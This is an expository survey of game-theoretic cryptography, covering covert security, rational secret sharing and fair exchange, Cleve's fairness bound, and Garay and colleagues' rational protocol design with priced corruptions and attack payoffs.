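The efficiency gap that motivated covert security still exists. *ECHO* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares protocols for three parties of whom at most one is corrupt, a setting in which joint computation is especially fast. Malicious security in this setting is often only a tenth as efficient as semi-honest security. For arithmetic circuits, the online phase of the paper's covert protocol is 1.26 times slower than the semi-honest version and more than 5.59 times faster than the malicious one. For circuits of logic gates, the covert protocol improves on the best malicious protocol by a factor of five, and on machine-learning tasks by up to eight.

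Duan and colleagues give 50% as an example of a detection probability. At that level, the saving is worthwhile only if a cheater would lose more by being caught than they would gain by succeeding, and if the honest parties can tolerate undetected attacks. *Robust Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* addresses the second condition with protocols that limit what an undetected cheater learns and keep the result correct. The first condition still depends on estimates of *g* and *p*. *Honorific Security* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to choose ε properly before a protocol runs as an open question.

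## When every participant is self-interested: secret sharing and fair exchange

The models of timid attackers and covert cheaters all include honest parties. Another branch of the field assumes that every participant is self-interested and follows the protocol only if no other strategy serves them better. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010), consider this more realistic than assuming that some parties will honestly follow instructions. It also makes simple tasks harder. The classical analysis of Shamir's scheme, for example, assumes that enough participants will reveal their shares, but selfish participants may have no reason to.

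### Why selfish participants keep their shares

Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, studied participants whose utility depends only on who learns the secret. Each participant most wants to learn it and, secondarily, wants as few others as possible to learn it. The dealer signs the shares, so nobody can pass off a false one, and everyone who sends a share does so simultaneously.

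If any *m* of the *n* shares determine the secret, Alice's decision depends on how many of the others send theirs:

- Fewer than *m* − 1: Alice can't learn the secret either way, and her share could only help somebody else.
- Exactly *m* − 1: Alice learns the secret by adding her own share. If she keeps it to herself, those who sent theirs are one share short.
- At least *m*: everyone learns the secret whatever Alice does.

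Withholding a share is never worse than sending it and is sometimes better, so in game-theoretic terms withholding "weakly dominates" sending. When there are only two participants and both shares are needed, withholding is always better. In the table, a participant gets 10 for learning the secret alone, 4 if both learn it, 0 if neither does, and −1 if only the other does.

| | Bob sends | Bob withholds |
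|---|---|---|
| **Alice sends** | 4, 4 | −1, 10 |
| **Alice withholds** | 10, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both withhold and get 0, although both would rather have 4.

If more than *m* people take part, everyone sending their share is a Nash equilibrium, because the secret can still be reconstructed if one person withholds theirs. In *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited*, Gordon and Katz (2006) still expect people to withhold their shares, because they lose nothing by doing so and might gain if some of the others withhold too.

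### A known last round

In a longer protocol, the others could punish Alice for withholding something in one round by sending nothing in the next. This threat doesn't work in the last round, so if everyone knows which round is last, nobody reveals anything in it. Silence in the round before that then can't be punished either, so nobody reveals anything there, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction.

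Halpern and Teague proved a theorem based on this argument. They look for a Nash equilibrium that survives repeated deletion of all weakly dominated strategies, including those that become weakly dominated after earlier deletions. If the protocol has a commonly known maximum length, no such equilibrium lets anyone learn the secret. The proof is harder than the sketch suggests, because a strategy counts as dominated only if the opposing strategies against which it does worse have not already been deleted. Halpern and Teague therefore had to work out almost completely which strategies are deleted at each step. They also note that the theorem fails for some other refinements of Nash equilibrium, including "trembling hand" equilibrium, in which strategies must remain sensible when the other players occasionally make mistakes.

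A similar theorem covers joint computation, including fair exchange, in which two parties trade secrets and neither wants to hand over its own first. Halpern and Teague found that every fair exchange protocol they could locate had a known maximum length.

### A real round that nobody can recognise

The remedy is to hide which round will reveal the secret. In Halpern and Teague's protocol for three participants, the dealer issues fresh shares for each attempt, and Alice, Bob and Carol each secretly toss a coin that lands heads with probability α. They exchange masked bits to find out whether the number of heads is odd, without learning who tossed what. If it is odd, everyone who tossed heads sends their share. Either all three tossed heads and they all learn the secret, or only one did and nobody learns it. Requiring an odd number rules out two heads, in which case the person with tails would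 have all three shares.

When Alice has heads and the number is odd, she doesn't know whether the others both have heads or both have tails. If she withholds her share, she learns the secret alone in the first case. In the second, the others notice the missing share and stop for good. The chance of the first case is α²/(α² + (1 − α)²). With payoffs of 10, 4 and 0, this chance must be below 0.4 to deter her, so α must be below about 0.45. By Halpern and Teague's formula of 5/α³, the protocol then takes at least 55 rounds on average.

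Halpern and Teague also claimed that two participants cannot solve the problem at all. Gordon and Katz found that the proof assumes the dealer only ever issues shares of the real secret. Without this assumption, a simpler protocol works for any number of participants, including two:

1. With probability β, the dealer issues shares of the real secret. Otherwise, the dealer issues shares of a fake value that everyone would recognise as fake.
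2. All participants broadcast their shares at the same time and reconstruct the value.
3. If the value is a possible secret, they have finished. If it is fake and everyone sent a share, they start again with new shares. If someone withheld a share and the secret did not come out, the others never send anything again.

For example, the secret might be a digit from 0 to 9, with arithmetic modulo 11 as before and 10 as the fake value. Alice's share on its own is consistent with all eleven values, so she can't tell whether the round is real.

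Let *U*⁺ be the value of learning the secret alone, *U* the value of everyone learning it, and *U*⁻ the value of nobody learning it. If Alice withholds her share, she learns the secret alone with probability β and otherwise never learns it, so she has no reason to withhold if

*U* > β · *U*⁺ + (1 − β) · *U*⁻.

With values of 10, 4 and 0, this becomes 4 > 10β, so β must be below 0.4. The real round comes after 1/β rounds on average, which is therefore more than 2.5. A designer could choose β = 1/4 to leave some margin. The protocol then takes four rounds on average, and withholding is worth an expected 2.5, compared with 4 for following the protocol. If learning the secret alone is worth 1,000, β must be below 0.004, and the average rises above 250 rounds.

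The calculation assumes that a cheater who withholds in a fake round gets nothing, but Alice can still guess the secret. Kol and Naor's *Games For Exchanging Information* therefore requires that no possible secret be too likely from the start. If all ten digits are equally likely, a guess is worth 1 to Alice, provided Bob doesn't guess too. Withholding is then worth 10β + (1 − β), so β must be below one third. If the secret is a single random bit, guessing is worth 5, which is more than she gets from the protocol, so she won't take part, whatever the value of β.

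For larger groups, Halpern and Teague appoint three leaders, who collect the others' shares and run the coin protocol among themselves. Gordon and Katz point out that this creates a second equilibrium, in which the leaders reconstruct the secret and tell nobody else, and they propose a protocol that needs no leaders.

### Encryption that someone could eventually break

Secret sharing loses much of its purpose if the dealer has to return for every round. Gordon and Katz replace the dealer with a joint computation. The participants enter their original signed shares and receive new shares of either the real secret or a fake one. With two participants, this step is only computationally secure.

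Kol and Naor argue in *Cryptography and Game Theory* that this again gives the protocol a known last round. Alice can follow the protocol while testing one possible key in each round. If there are *K* keys, she is sure to have the right one by round *K*, and so is everyone else who does the same. Nobody then has a reason to cooperate in round *K* or, by backward induction, in any earlier round.

With β = 1/4, however, the chance that the protocol lasts even 1,000 rounds is about 10^(−125), and *K* might be 2^128. The induction leads Alice to withhold her share in round 1 only if she reasons perfectly about events that will almost certainly never happen and is sure that Bob does too. Kol and Naor still consider the problem serious, because the induction turns a flaw in an extremely rare event into a flaw in round 1. By contrast, the "pseudo-Nash equilibrium" of Psomas and colleagues disregards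 any gain that arises only with negligible probability, such as one from a lucky guess at a key.

Kol and Naor's own solution is an encryption scheme with two kinds of public key, which look the same to anyone without the private key. Messages encrypted with a "meaningful" key can be read with the private key. Messages encrypted with a "meaningless" key contain no information, even for someone with unlimited computing power. In each round, the participants jointly generate a key without learning which kind it is, broadcast their encrypted shares, check that the encryptions are valid, and only then reveal the key's random seed. If the key was meaningless, they try again. Alice gains nothing by attacking messages from earlier rounds, because those messages never contained anything about the secret. The protocol also resists coalitions smaller than the number needed to recover the secret.

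*Games For Exchanging Information* avoids encryption. In the version for two participants, the dealer gives each of them a list of possible secrets, and the shorter list matches the beginning of the longer one. The participants read out their lists together, one entry at a time, and the real secret is the first entry that appears only on the longer list. Neither knows who has the longer list. Random masks hide the coming entries, and pauses of random length stop the holder of the shorter list from exploiting the moment that list runs out. The lists have a finite average length but no maximum. The lack of a maximum is necessary, since Kol and Naor prove that if the shares come from a finite set, two participants with these preferences have no Nash equilibrium in which they learn the secret by broadcasting, even with unlimited rounds.

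### How strong an equilibrium has to be

A plain Nash equilibrium is a weak guarantee here, as the case with more than *m* participants shows. Halpern and Teague meant repeated deletion of dominated strategies to exclude such solutions, but Kol and Naor show that it excludes too little. One strategy that survives is to broadcast one's share in the first round and stay silent forever after. It survives because one can always invent opponents against whom it does best, such as people who reveal their own shares only if Alice speaks in round 1. Gordon and Katz use invented opponents of the same kind to prove that their protocol survives deletion.

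Kol and Naor instead propose strict equilibrium, in which every deviation makes a player worse off, except those that don't affect the outcome, such as staying on after learning the secret. A strict equilibrium leaves a margin for error. In the example with β = 1/4, a player who withholds loses 1.5, so small mistakes about the payoffs or the other players' intentions don't change the best strategy. When everyone broadcasts once and more than *m* people take part, the margin is zero, so even the slightest suspicion that others may stay silent makes silence the better strategy.

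### Gains that nobody can observe

Choosing β requires some knowledge of *U*⁺, the value of learning the secret alone. Halpern and Teague acknowledge this but consider it reasonable in practice, since the designer needs only an upper limit on *U*⁺. Asharov and Lindell object in *Utility Dependence in Correct and Fair Rational Secret Sharing* that people may not know their own utilities, let alone anyone else's, and may have reasons to lie about them.

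Misestimating a participant's payoffs can ruin the protocol. With β = 1/4, if learning the secret alone is actually worth 20 to Alice, withholding has an expected value of 5 and following the protocol is worth 4, so she withholds in the first round. With probability 1/4 she learns the secret alone, and otherwise nobody learns it. If Bob reasons the same way and also withholds, nobody learns it in either case.

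Asharov and Lindell prove that no two-party protocol of feasible length works for every *U*⁺. They first show that such a protocol would have to be fair even against a malicious party. If a malicious Alice could learn the secret alone with probability 1/1,000, then a rational Alice who valued learning it alone at more than 4,000 would try to do so, because the attempt would be worth more than the 4 she gets by cooperating. This is enough to rule out such protocols when the parties speak in turn, because they would make fair coin tossing possible.

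A second proof covers simultaneous broadcast as well. In any round, Alice can stop before sending her message and still receive Bob's, so the protocol must ensure that a single message never gives her much of an advantage. This limits how fast the parties can approach the secret. If *U*⁻⁻ is a party's payoff when only the other one learns the secret, the average number of rounds must be more than 1/(8√*b*), where *b* is the smaller of the two parties' values of (*U* − *U*⁻⁻)/(*U*⁺ − *U*⁻⁻). For *U*⁺ = 1,000,000, *U* = 4 and a payoff of 0 for anyone who doesn't learn the secret, the average must be more than 62.5 rounds. Gordon and Katz's protocol takes more than 250,000. A more efficient protocol may exist, but any protocol needs more rounds as *U*⁺ grows.

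With three or more participants, Asharov and Lindell need no estimate if they relax the preferences slightly. Each participant still most wants to learn the secret alone, but once one other participant knows it, they don't care how many more find out. For three participants, the dealer draws a random string *r* and issues separate sets of shares for *r*, the secret *s*, and *r* ⊕ *s*. Recovering *r* or *s* takes all three participants, but any two can recover *r* ⊕ *s*.

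1. Alice, Bob and Carol reveal their shares of *r* simultaneously.
2. They reveal their shares of *s* one after another. After Alice and Bob have done so, Carol can work out the secret and may keep her own share.
3. Alice and Bob recover *r* ⊕ *s* with a protocol like Gordon and Katz's, using β = 1/2, and then remove *r*.

If anyone refuses in step 1, or if Alice or Bob refuses in step 2, they all stop. By step 3, neither Alice nor Bob can be the only one to learn the secret, so neither can get more than 4. Withholding is worth ½ · 4 + ½ · 0 = 2, whatever *U*⁺ is. The relaxed preferences suit a secret that is valuable mainly to a sole owner, such as an unannounced discovery, but not one that loses value with every additional competitor who knows it. Asharov and Lindell also cite earlier work by Abraham and colleagues, which needs no estimate of the utilities if fewer than a third of the shares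 are enough to recover the secret.

### Taking turns, and false secrets

Except for Kol and Naor's work, these positive results rely on simultaneous broadcast. Without it, Alice and Bob would each wait to see the other's share before sending their own. True simultaneity is hard to arrange over a network, so Kol and Naor adapted their lists for participants who speak in turn. The order changes randomly from round to round, and the dealer gives the short list to whoever is due to speak last in the real round.

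This version has a new weakness. A participant who falls silent too early makes the other accept a fake entry as the real secret. The quitter doesn't learn the secret either, so Kol and Naor assume that nobody will do this. Asharov and Lindell disagree, because misleading a rival may be worth more than knowing the secret, for instance if the rival then loses its reputation by acting on false information. They prove that when two parties speak in turn, no single protocol can prevent this deception for every value a party might place on it. If the designer knows that value, adding enough rounds in which only the second speaker knows the entry is fake removes the incentive to deceive, because a first speaker who quits in one of these rounds deceives nobody.

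### A few honest participants

Ong and colleagues found that having a few honest participants among many selfish ones makes the task much easier. In their protocol, participants broadcast their shares in a fixed order. If *t* shares are needed and any of the first *t* − 1 participants fails to send a valid share, everyone after them stays silent.

For example, suppose 100 participants speak in turn, ten of them are honest, and 51 shares are needed to recover the secret. The first 50 can't learn the secret unless someone in the second half also speaks. A selfish participant in the second half has no reason to speak, since the first 50 shares plus its own already reveal the secret, but an honest one will speak anyway. If the ten honest participants are at random positions, the chance that they are all in the first half is about 1 in 1,700. Each of the first 50 will therefore almost certainly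 learn the secret by sending a share, and gets nothing by withholding it.

The protocol takes two rounds of ordinary, non-simultaneous broadcast. The designer doesn't have to estimate *U*⁺ either, because nobody in the first half can learn the secret alone. The equilibrium is an exact trembling-hand equilibrium, although there is a small chance that the secret isn't reconstructed. These properties depend on some participants revealing their shares without benefiting, out of what Ong and colleagues call "altruism or laziness", and on everyone else believing that such participants exist.

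### Why two malicious parties cannot be fair

Secret sharing is a special case of joint computation in which a dealer prepares the inputs. In the general case, two parties compute a function of their own inputs. Cleve's theorem on coin tossing implies that if one of them may be malicious, then for some functions no protocol can guarantee that either both get the result or neither does.

The proof applies to a coin-tossing protocol of *r* rounds, with one message in each direction per round. At every point, each party has a fallback bit that it would output if the other stopped. Before the first message, the two fallback bits are independent and agree half of the time. At the end they always agree, so the probability of agreement rises by one half over 2*r* messages, and at least one message raises it by 1/(4*r*) or more. The party that receives this message can look at its new bit and then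 decide whether to stop, which biases the other party's coin by an amount on the order of 1/*r*. More rounds reduce the bias, but no protocol of feasible length makes it negligible.

The same limit applies to other functions. If Alice and Bob could fairly compute the XOR, *x* ⊕ *y*, of their private bits, they could each enter a random bit and use the result as a fair coin. Some functions have completely fair protocols, but researchers know of relatively few.

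### Rational parties and the incentive to compute

Asharov, Canetti and Hazay, in *Towards a Game Theoretic View of Secure Computation* (2011), asked whether rational parties can do better. In their model, the parties follow the protocol but may stop at any point. They express privacy, correctness and fairness each as the claim that running the protocol to the end is an equilibrium under particular utilities. For privacy, a party loses 1 if the other correctly guesses which of two inputs the party used. For fairness, a party gets +1 if only it has the right result, −1 if only the other does, and 0 if both or neither do.

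With these fairness utilities, no protocol of feasible length can give both parties the right result with a probability noticeably above one half. A probability of exactly one half is possible with a joint computation that tosses a coin and gives the parties either two right results or two wrong ones. Whoever sees their result first doesn't know whether it is right. If they stop, the other party guesses between the two possible results and is also right half of the time, so stopping brings no advantage.

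Groce and Katz, in *Fair Computation with Rational Players* (2012), traced the negative result to the choice of utilities. If Alice and Bob compute the XOR of random bits and both get it right, each receives 0. If they each guess without communicating, the expected payoff is ¼ · 1 + ¼ · (−1) + ½ · 0, which is also 0, so they have no reason to use even a perfectly trusted party. If the payoff when both are right rises to ½ and the others stay the same, the expected payoff from guessing is only 1/8, and both strictly prefer to compute the function.

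Groce and Katz prove that this is enough in general. Whenever both parties would strictly prefer to use a trusted party that computes the function, a protocol without one exists that is a computational Nash equilibrium, meaning that no feasible deviation gains more than a negligible amount. Like the protocols for secret sharing, it hides the real round:

1. A joint computation secretly draws the number *i*\* of the real round. Each round is the real one with probability *p*, if none before it was.
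2. For every round before *i*\*, it prepares a guess for each party, drawn in the same way as the party would guess alone. From round *i*\* onwards, it prepares the right result. It splits every value between the two parties.
3. In each round, Bob sends Alice what she needs to read her value, and then Alice does the same for Bob. If one of them stops, the other outputs the last value it has read.

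Bob always gets his value second, so he never gains by stopping. Alice gains only if she stops in exactly the real round. Let *a* be her payoff when both are right, *b* her payoff when only she is, *u* the most she can expect if she refuses to take part, and *q* the smallest probability that her guessing method gives to any result. Groce and Katz show that she has no reason to stop if

*p* < *q* · (*a* − *u*)/(*b* − *u*).

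In the XOR example, *a* = ½, *b* = 1, *u* = 1/8 and *q* = ½, so *p* must be below 3/14. With *p* = 0.2, the real round is the fifth on average. If Alice stops after Bob's first message, she expects 0.25, half of what she gets by continuing.

Cleve's theorem still applies to this protocol. A malicious Alice who stops after the first message has the right result 60% of the time, compared with 50% for Bob. The protocol also has a fixed number of rounds, which Halpern and Teague's theorem gives a reason to avoid. Groce and Katz accept the fixed number because they require only a computational Nash equilibrium. Alice could gain by stopping in the last round only if the real round had not come earlier, and with 100 rounds and *p* = 0.2, the chance that it had not is less than one in a billion.

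In the XOR example, the parties may stop early but cannot lie about their inputs. If they can lie, the example fails even with a trusted party. Alice can enter the opposite of her bit and flip the wrong result she receives to get the right one, while Bob believes the wrong one. This raises her utility from ½ to 1. Groce and Katz also prove their theorem for parties who may lie, but only for functions and utilities that make honesty with a trusted party strictly better. Halpern and Teague had already used XOR to show that parties can gain by lying, citing work by Shoham and Tennenholtz on which functions give selfish people a reason to tell the truth. McGrew, Porter and Shoham, in *Towards a General Theory of Non-Cooperative Computation*, extended Shoham and Tennenholtz's work to people who want not only to know the result and keep it from others, but also to protect their own inputs or discover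 those of others. They analyse all 24 orders in which a person might rank these four aims.

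## Designing against an attacker who pays for each corruption

The participants in rational secret sharing distrust one another. When a company runs a protocol on ten of its own servers, the servers all follow its instructions, but an outsider may break into some of them. *Rational Protocol Design* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2013) treats this as a game between the protocol's designer and an outside attacker. As in Groce and colleagues' work on Byzantine agreement, uncorrupted parties follow the protocol whatever their incentives. There is no corruption threshold, so the attacker may take over any number of parties, but it has to pay for each one.

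### The attack game

The designer first publishes a protocol Π, and the attacker studies it and responds with an attack *A*. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves and a follower responds with full knowledge of that move. The designer therefore has to anticipate the attack when choosing Π.

If *u*(Π, *A*) is the attacker's utility, the designer's utility is −*u*(Π, *A*), so one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker will choose the attack that pays most, and the designer therefore looks for the protocol whose best attack pays least:

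min over Π of max over *A* of *u*(Π, *A*).

The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the attacker's plan contains a best response to every protocol the designer could have published. Garay and colleagues let both players fall short of their best response by a negligible amount.

The attack game avoids the difficulty that breakable encryption caused in rational secret sharing. The designer and the attacker can take unlimited time to choose their programs, and only the programs themselves (the protocol and the attack) have to run in feasible time. The game also has only two moves, so there is no long chain of rounds for backward induction to unravel.

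### Pricing a breach

Three payoffs were enough for Byzantine agreement. For protocols in general, Garay and colleagues use the ideal functionality and the simulator to measure what an attack achieves.

They start by weakening the ideal functionality *F*. The weaker version, written ⟨*F*⟩, does the same job but also accepts extra commands from the simulator, each of which causes a particular breach. Suppose two companies want to know whether both would accept a merger. Each enters "yes" or "no", and *F* announces a merger only if both entered "yes". For joint computations like this one, ⟨*F*⟩ has two extra commands:

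- Break privacy: the simulator names inputs for the corrupted parties and sees the result they would give, but ⟨*F*⟩ doesn't record them as the official inputs.
- Break correctness: the simulator replaces the honest parties' result with a value of its choice.

With the privacy command, a corrupted company can try "yes", find out whether the other side is willing, and then submit "no". With *F* alone, it could find this out only by submitting "yes", and a willing partner would then learn its answer too. Garay and colleagues deliberately limit this breach by letting the simulator try only one input for each corrupted party, so it can't try them all.

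The designer then puts a price on each event. Let γp be the attacker's payoff for breaking privacy, γc the payoff for breaking correctness and γ$ the price of corrupting one party. The expected payoff is

*U* = γp · Pr[privacy broken] + γc · Pr[correctness broken] − γ$ · (expected number of corrupted parties).

Suppose breaking privacy pays the attacker γp = 4 and corrupting a party costs γ$ = 1. An attack that corrupts one party and breaks only privacy, with probability 0.3, is then worth 0.3 · 4 − 1 = 0.2. Other events can have prices too. Garay and colleagues point out that a negative payoff for being caught turns the model into one for covert adversaries. *Security and Privacy of Incentive-Driven Mechanisms* (Lu, 2022) applies the framework to online games and penalizes the invalid messages through which players could collude.

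Many simulators may reproduce the same attack using different commands, so Garay and colleagues score the attack by the simulator that gives the lowest payoff. For example, an attacker who does nothing can be reproduced perfectly by a simulator that also does nothing, or by one that uses the privacy command and ignores the answer. Scoring by the second simulator would give the idle attacker a payoff of 4. Using the lowest payoff means that an attacker is rewarded only for breaches that the attack makes unavoidable. For the same reason, an attacker earns nothing for information that anyone could deduce from the result, such as a colleague's salary from the average of two salaries.

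Some attacks may have no simulator, even with the extra commands, because they do something that the designer's list of breaches doesn't cover. Garay and colleagues give these attacks an infinite score, so a designer can't improve a protocol's score by leaving a kind of harm off the list. But a designer can still underrate the worst attacks by allowing a breach and scoring it too low, for example by scoring a command that reveals every honest party's input as though it revealed only one.

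The last step concerns the environment, an imaginary program that chooses the honest parties' inputs, reads their outputs and can communicate with the attacker. The score assumes the environment that suits the attacker best:

*u*(Π, *A*) = max over *Z* of min over *S* of *U*(*S*, *Z*),

where *Z* is the environment and *S* ranges over the simulators that reproduce *A* in every environment. (Strictly, the maximum and minimum are a supremum and an infimum.) The designer doesn't need to know which inputs are likely, and the result still holds if the attacker already knows something about them. Fujita and colleagues' guessing game could hide an attack that works only on the message "retreat", but here the worst environment would always send "retreat", and the attack would receive its full score.

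### Attack-payoff security and optimality

A protocol is attack-payoff secure if the best attack on it earns at most negligibly more than the best attack on the trusted party *F*. When corruption costs money, the best attack on *F* is to corrupt nobody, which earns exactly 0, because the attacker gets no payoff for anything it can do to *F*.

A protocol that is secure in the classical sense against any number of malicious parties is also attack-payoff secure, because its simulators never need the extra commands. The converse is false for any particular set of prices. But Badertscher, Garay and colleagues note in *But Why Does It Work?* (2018) that the two notions coincide if the designer requires attack-payoff security for every possible utility function.

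Like the definition for Byzantine agreement, this one allows ties, such as a harmful attack that gains 5 and costs 5. Garay and colleagues' theorems exclude ties by requiring costs to exceed gains by a noticeable margin.

A protocol is attack-payoff optimal if no other protocol noticeably lowers the payoff of the attacker's best attack. Garay and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when publishing the protocol and the attacker's best reply to it form an equilibrium of the attack game. The comparison is meaningful only between protocols that rely on the same ideal resources, such as secure channels. Otherwise, the trivial protocol that uses *F* for the whole task would always be optimal.

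Optimality is useful when security is impossible. Under the classical definition, a protocol is secure only if it matches *F*, and by Cleve's theorem no protocol can do so for some two-party functions. A protocol that an attacker can exploit every time then counts as insecure, and so does one that fails once in a hundred runs. Attack payoffs distinguish the two because they are numerical. Garay, Katz and colleagues (2015) use these payoffs in *How Fair is Your Protocol?* to compare protocols by how much an attacker can earn from unfairness, and they look for the best protocols for two or more parties.

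Any such ranking depends on the attacker's payoffs. Suppose that, at the same cost, an attacker can always break privacy in one protocol and always break correctness in another. If the payoff for breaking privacy is γp = 6 and the payoff for breaking correctness is γc = 10, the protocol that loses privacy ranks higher, but swapping these values reverses the ranking.

### Making a corrupted majority too expensive

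Garay and colleagues apply the framework to jointly computing any function, and they require that honest parties always receive an output. They assume a public-key infrastructure, and their general protocols also rely on a standard assumption that certain functions are easy to invert only with a secret key.

Their first theorem covers attackers who don't value privacy breaches very highly. If

γp < (*n*/2) · γ$,

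an attack-payoff secure protocol exists for every function, against a static attacker who may corrupt any number of parties. The protocol is fully secure as long as fewer than half of the parties are corrupted, and it remains correct however many are. An attacker with half of the parties or more can therefore break only privacy.

With *n* = 10, γ$ = 1 and γp = 4, the condition is 4 < 5. The table shows the most an attacker could earn.

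| Parties corrupted | What the attacker can break | Highest payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 0 |
| 1 | nothing | −1 |
| 4 | nothing | −4 |
| 5 | privacy | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| 6 | privacy | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| 9 | privacy | 4 − 9 = −5 |

The attacker's best response is to corrupt none of the ten parties. A classical designer would have to assume that most of them stay honest, but here that follows from the corruption prices. The payoff for breaking correctness makes no difference, because the protocol stays correct in every row.

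If a privacy breach is worth 6, corrupting five parties nets 1, and the attacker can learn things it shouldn't every time the protocol runs. The assumption that every corruption costs the same can also fail. If all ten servers run the same software, an attacker may pay 1 to find a flaw in it and then break into the other nine for almost nothing. Five corruptions would then cost about 1, so a breach worth 4 would net about 3. Garay and colleagues' general model gives every set of parties its own price, which could represent shared flaws, but their theorems use a single price per party.

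### When both breaches are worth paying for

The impossibility theorem applies when the attacker can afford two different attacks. If there is a number *t* ≥ *n*/2 such that

γp > *t* · γ$ and γc > (*n* − *t*) · γ$,

then for some functions no protocol of feasible length is attack-payoff secure. With ten parties and a price of 1, payoffs of 20 for each breach meet the condition for *t* = 5.

The theorem relies on a classical result. Protocols designed for an honest majority can guarantee everyone an output, but they lose all security if the majority is corrupt. Those designed for any number of corruptions can't guarantee an output if even one party cheats. Ishai, Katz and colleagues (2010) prove in *On Achieving the "Best of Both Worlds" in Secure Multiparty Computation* that no general method combines the advantages of both.

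The two guarantees conflict because, if *n* − *t* parties stop responding, the other *t* must be able to finish the computation without them. If those *t* parties are the corrupted ones, then for some functions they can use the same ability to try out results in private. For these functions, a designer can prevent the attacker from blocking the computation or from trying out results in private, but not both.

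Garay and colleagues also give a protocol for adaptive attackers, who can choose which parties to corrupt while the protocol runs. It is attack-payoff secure for every function if some *t* ≥ *n*/2 satisfies

γp + γc < *t* · γ$ and γc < (*n* − *t*) · γ$.

These conditions suit a protocol that loses its guarantees in stages. Suppose there are ten parties, *t* = 7, and the attacker pays 1 per corruption, earning γp = 4 for breaking privacy and γc = 2 for breaking correctness. If the protocol is fully secure against one or two corruptions, an attacker who corrupts one party loses 1. If three to six corruptions can break only correctness, the attacker earns at most 2 − 3 = −1. Seven or more might break both properties, but the attacker still earns at most 6 − 7 = −1.

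The theorem can also apply when the payoff for breaking privacy is too high for the static theorem, as long as the payoff for breaking correctness is low. For example, γp = 7 and γc = 0.5 satisfy both conditions with *t* = 8.

The theorems don't cover every case. If γp = 4 and γc = 3, the adaptive theorem doesn't apply, because its first condition requires *t* to be at least 8 and its second requires *t* to be at most 6. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply either, because breaking privacy is worth less than the cost of five corruptions. The designer has a secure protocol against static attackers, but these results don't settle whether one exists against adaptive attackers.

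### Two parties, and a coin toss to decide who learns first

With two parties, a single corruption already gives the attacker half of them. Garay and colleagues therefore look for an optimal protocol when γp and γc are both greater than γ$. Unfairness is the main danger, since whoever learns the result first can refuse to pass it on. Their protocol makes the order random:

1. Alice and Bob run a joint computation that is secure with abort. It computes the result, splits it into two shares, and picks one of them at random to learn the result first. The shares are authenticated, so neither can pass off a false one.
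2. The other person sends their share to whoever goes first, who can now read the result.
3. Whoever went first sends their own share back.

If Alice stops before reading the result, Bob substitutes a default value for her input and computes the function himself. The protocol must end there, because if they started again, a corrupted Alice could keep stopping until she was drawn to go first.

Suppose the attacker pays γ$ to corrupt Alice. With probability one half, Bob is the first to learn the output, so Alice must send her share before she has learned anything. If she refuses, Bob uses the default input in place of hers. She could also have given that input to a trusted party, so there is no breach.

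With probability one half, Alice goes first. She can read the result and keep her share from Bob, and the simulator then needs one of the extra commands. It might use the privacy command to see the result and then officially enter the default input. Or it might officially enter Alice's real input and use the correctness command to replace Bob's result. The cheapest simulator uses whichever command has the lower payoff, so the attack earns at most

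½ · min(γp, γc) − γ$.

If γp = 6, γc = 10 and γ$ = 1, this is 3 − 1 = 2. If Alice always went first, an attacker could corrupt her and earn 6 − 1 = 5. Corrupting both parties would cost 2 and leave no honest party to harm.

In Garay and colleagues' proof sketch, the simulator can choose either command, but for many functions the choice depends on what Bob does when Alice withholds her share. If he computes the result with a default input, the simulator must use the privacy command, because it can't predict that result and so can't substitute it for the official one. If he reports an error, the simulator must use the correctness command, because *F* never returns an error. A designer who knows which payoff is smaller can choose the rule for Bob that leads to it. With payoffs of 6 for privacy and 10 for correctness, Bob should use the default input.

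Garay and colleagues also prove that for some functions no protocol can reduce the attacker's payoff below this bound. The protocol is therefore optimal for those functions, even though it is insecure.

The result applies only to static attackers. An adaptive attacker who can see which way the first share travels could wait, corrupt the person who receives it, and earn 6 − 1 = 5 every time.

The bound also shows that the impossibility theorem is too strong for static attackers. Suppose each breach is worth 1.5 and corruption costs 1. According to the impossibility theorem with *n* = 2 and *t* = 1, some functions have no attack-payoff secure protocol. But for any function, an attack on the protocol with the random order earns at most 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so the attacker does better not to attack. The theorem's condition compares the payoff of a breach with its cost as though the attack always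 succeeded. In the two-party case, security becomes impossible only if a static attacker values each breach at more than twice the cost of corruption.

### What the designer has to know

Most of these results need only bounds on the attacker's payoffs. The static theorem requires an upper bound on γp and a lower bound on γ$, but no information about γc. The adaptive theorem requires upper bounds on both payoffs and a lower bound on the price. In the two-party protocol, the designer needs to know which payoff is smaller to choose Bob's rule, and needs the amounts only to calculate how much an attacker can earn.

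Garay and colleagues list one exception, a theorem for functions that have "1/*p*-secure" protocols. *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* defines a protocol as 1/*p*-secure if nobody can tell it from the ideal world with probability greater than 1/*p* plus a negligible amount, where *p* is a polynomial in the security parameter. Intuitively, the protocol is completely fair except with probability 1/*p*. Gordon and Katz introduced the idea for two parties, and Beimel, Lindell and colleagues extended it to larger groups in *1/p-Secure Multiparty Computation without Honest Majority and the Best of Both Worlds*.

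For these functions, the designer can make cheating so unlikely to succeed that its expected payoff is less than the price of a corruption. With payoffs of 6 and 10 and a price of 1, an attack that achieves both breaches with probability 1/*p* earns 16/*p* − 1 on average. At *p* = 20, this is −0.2, so the attacker corrupts nobody. With the same two payoffs, the attacker earned 2 in the protocol with the random order, so that protocol is not optimal for these functions.

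The calculation suggests that bounds on the attacker's utilities are enough here too, although Garay and colleagues write that this theorem requires exact knowledge of them. If the payoffs add up to at most 16 and the price is at least 1, then *p* = 20 works whatever the exact values are. Elsewhere in the paper, Garay and colleagues describe the payoffs in this case as bounded above by constants. The price must be positive, since an attacker who corrupts parties for free gains from any chance of success, however large *p* is.

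### When the designer's loss differs from the attacker's gain

Garay and colleagues say that assuming a zero-sum game has some practical justification, and they leave other games for future work. The assumption is fairly harmless for attack-payoff security, because the definition refers only to the attacker's payoff. If every harmful attack loses money, it doesn't matter how much damage an attack would have done. For example, a hospital can use the static theorem even if a leak worth 4 to a thief would cost its patients 400.

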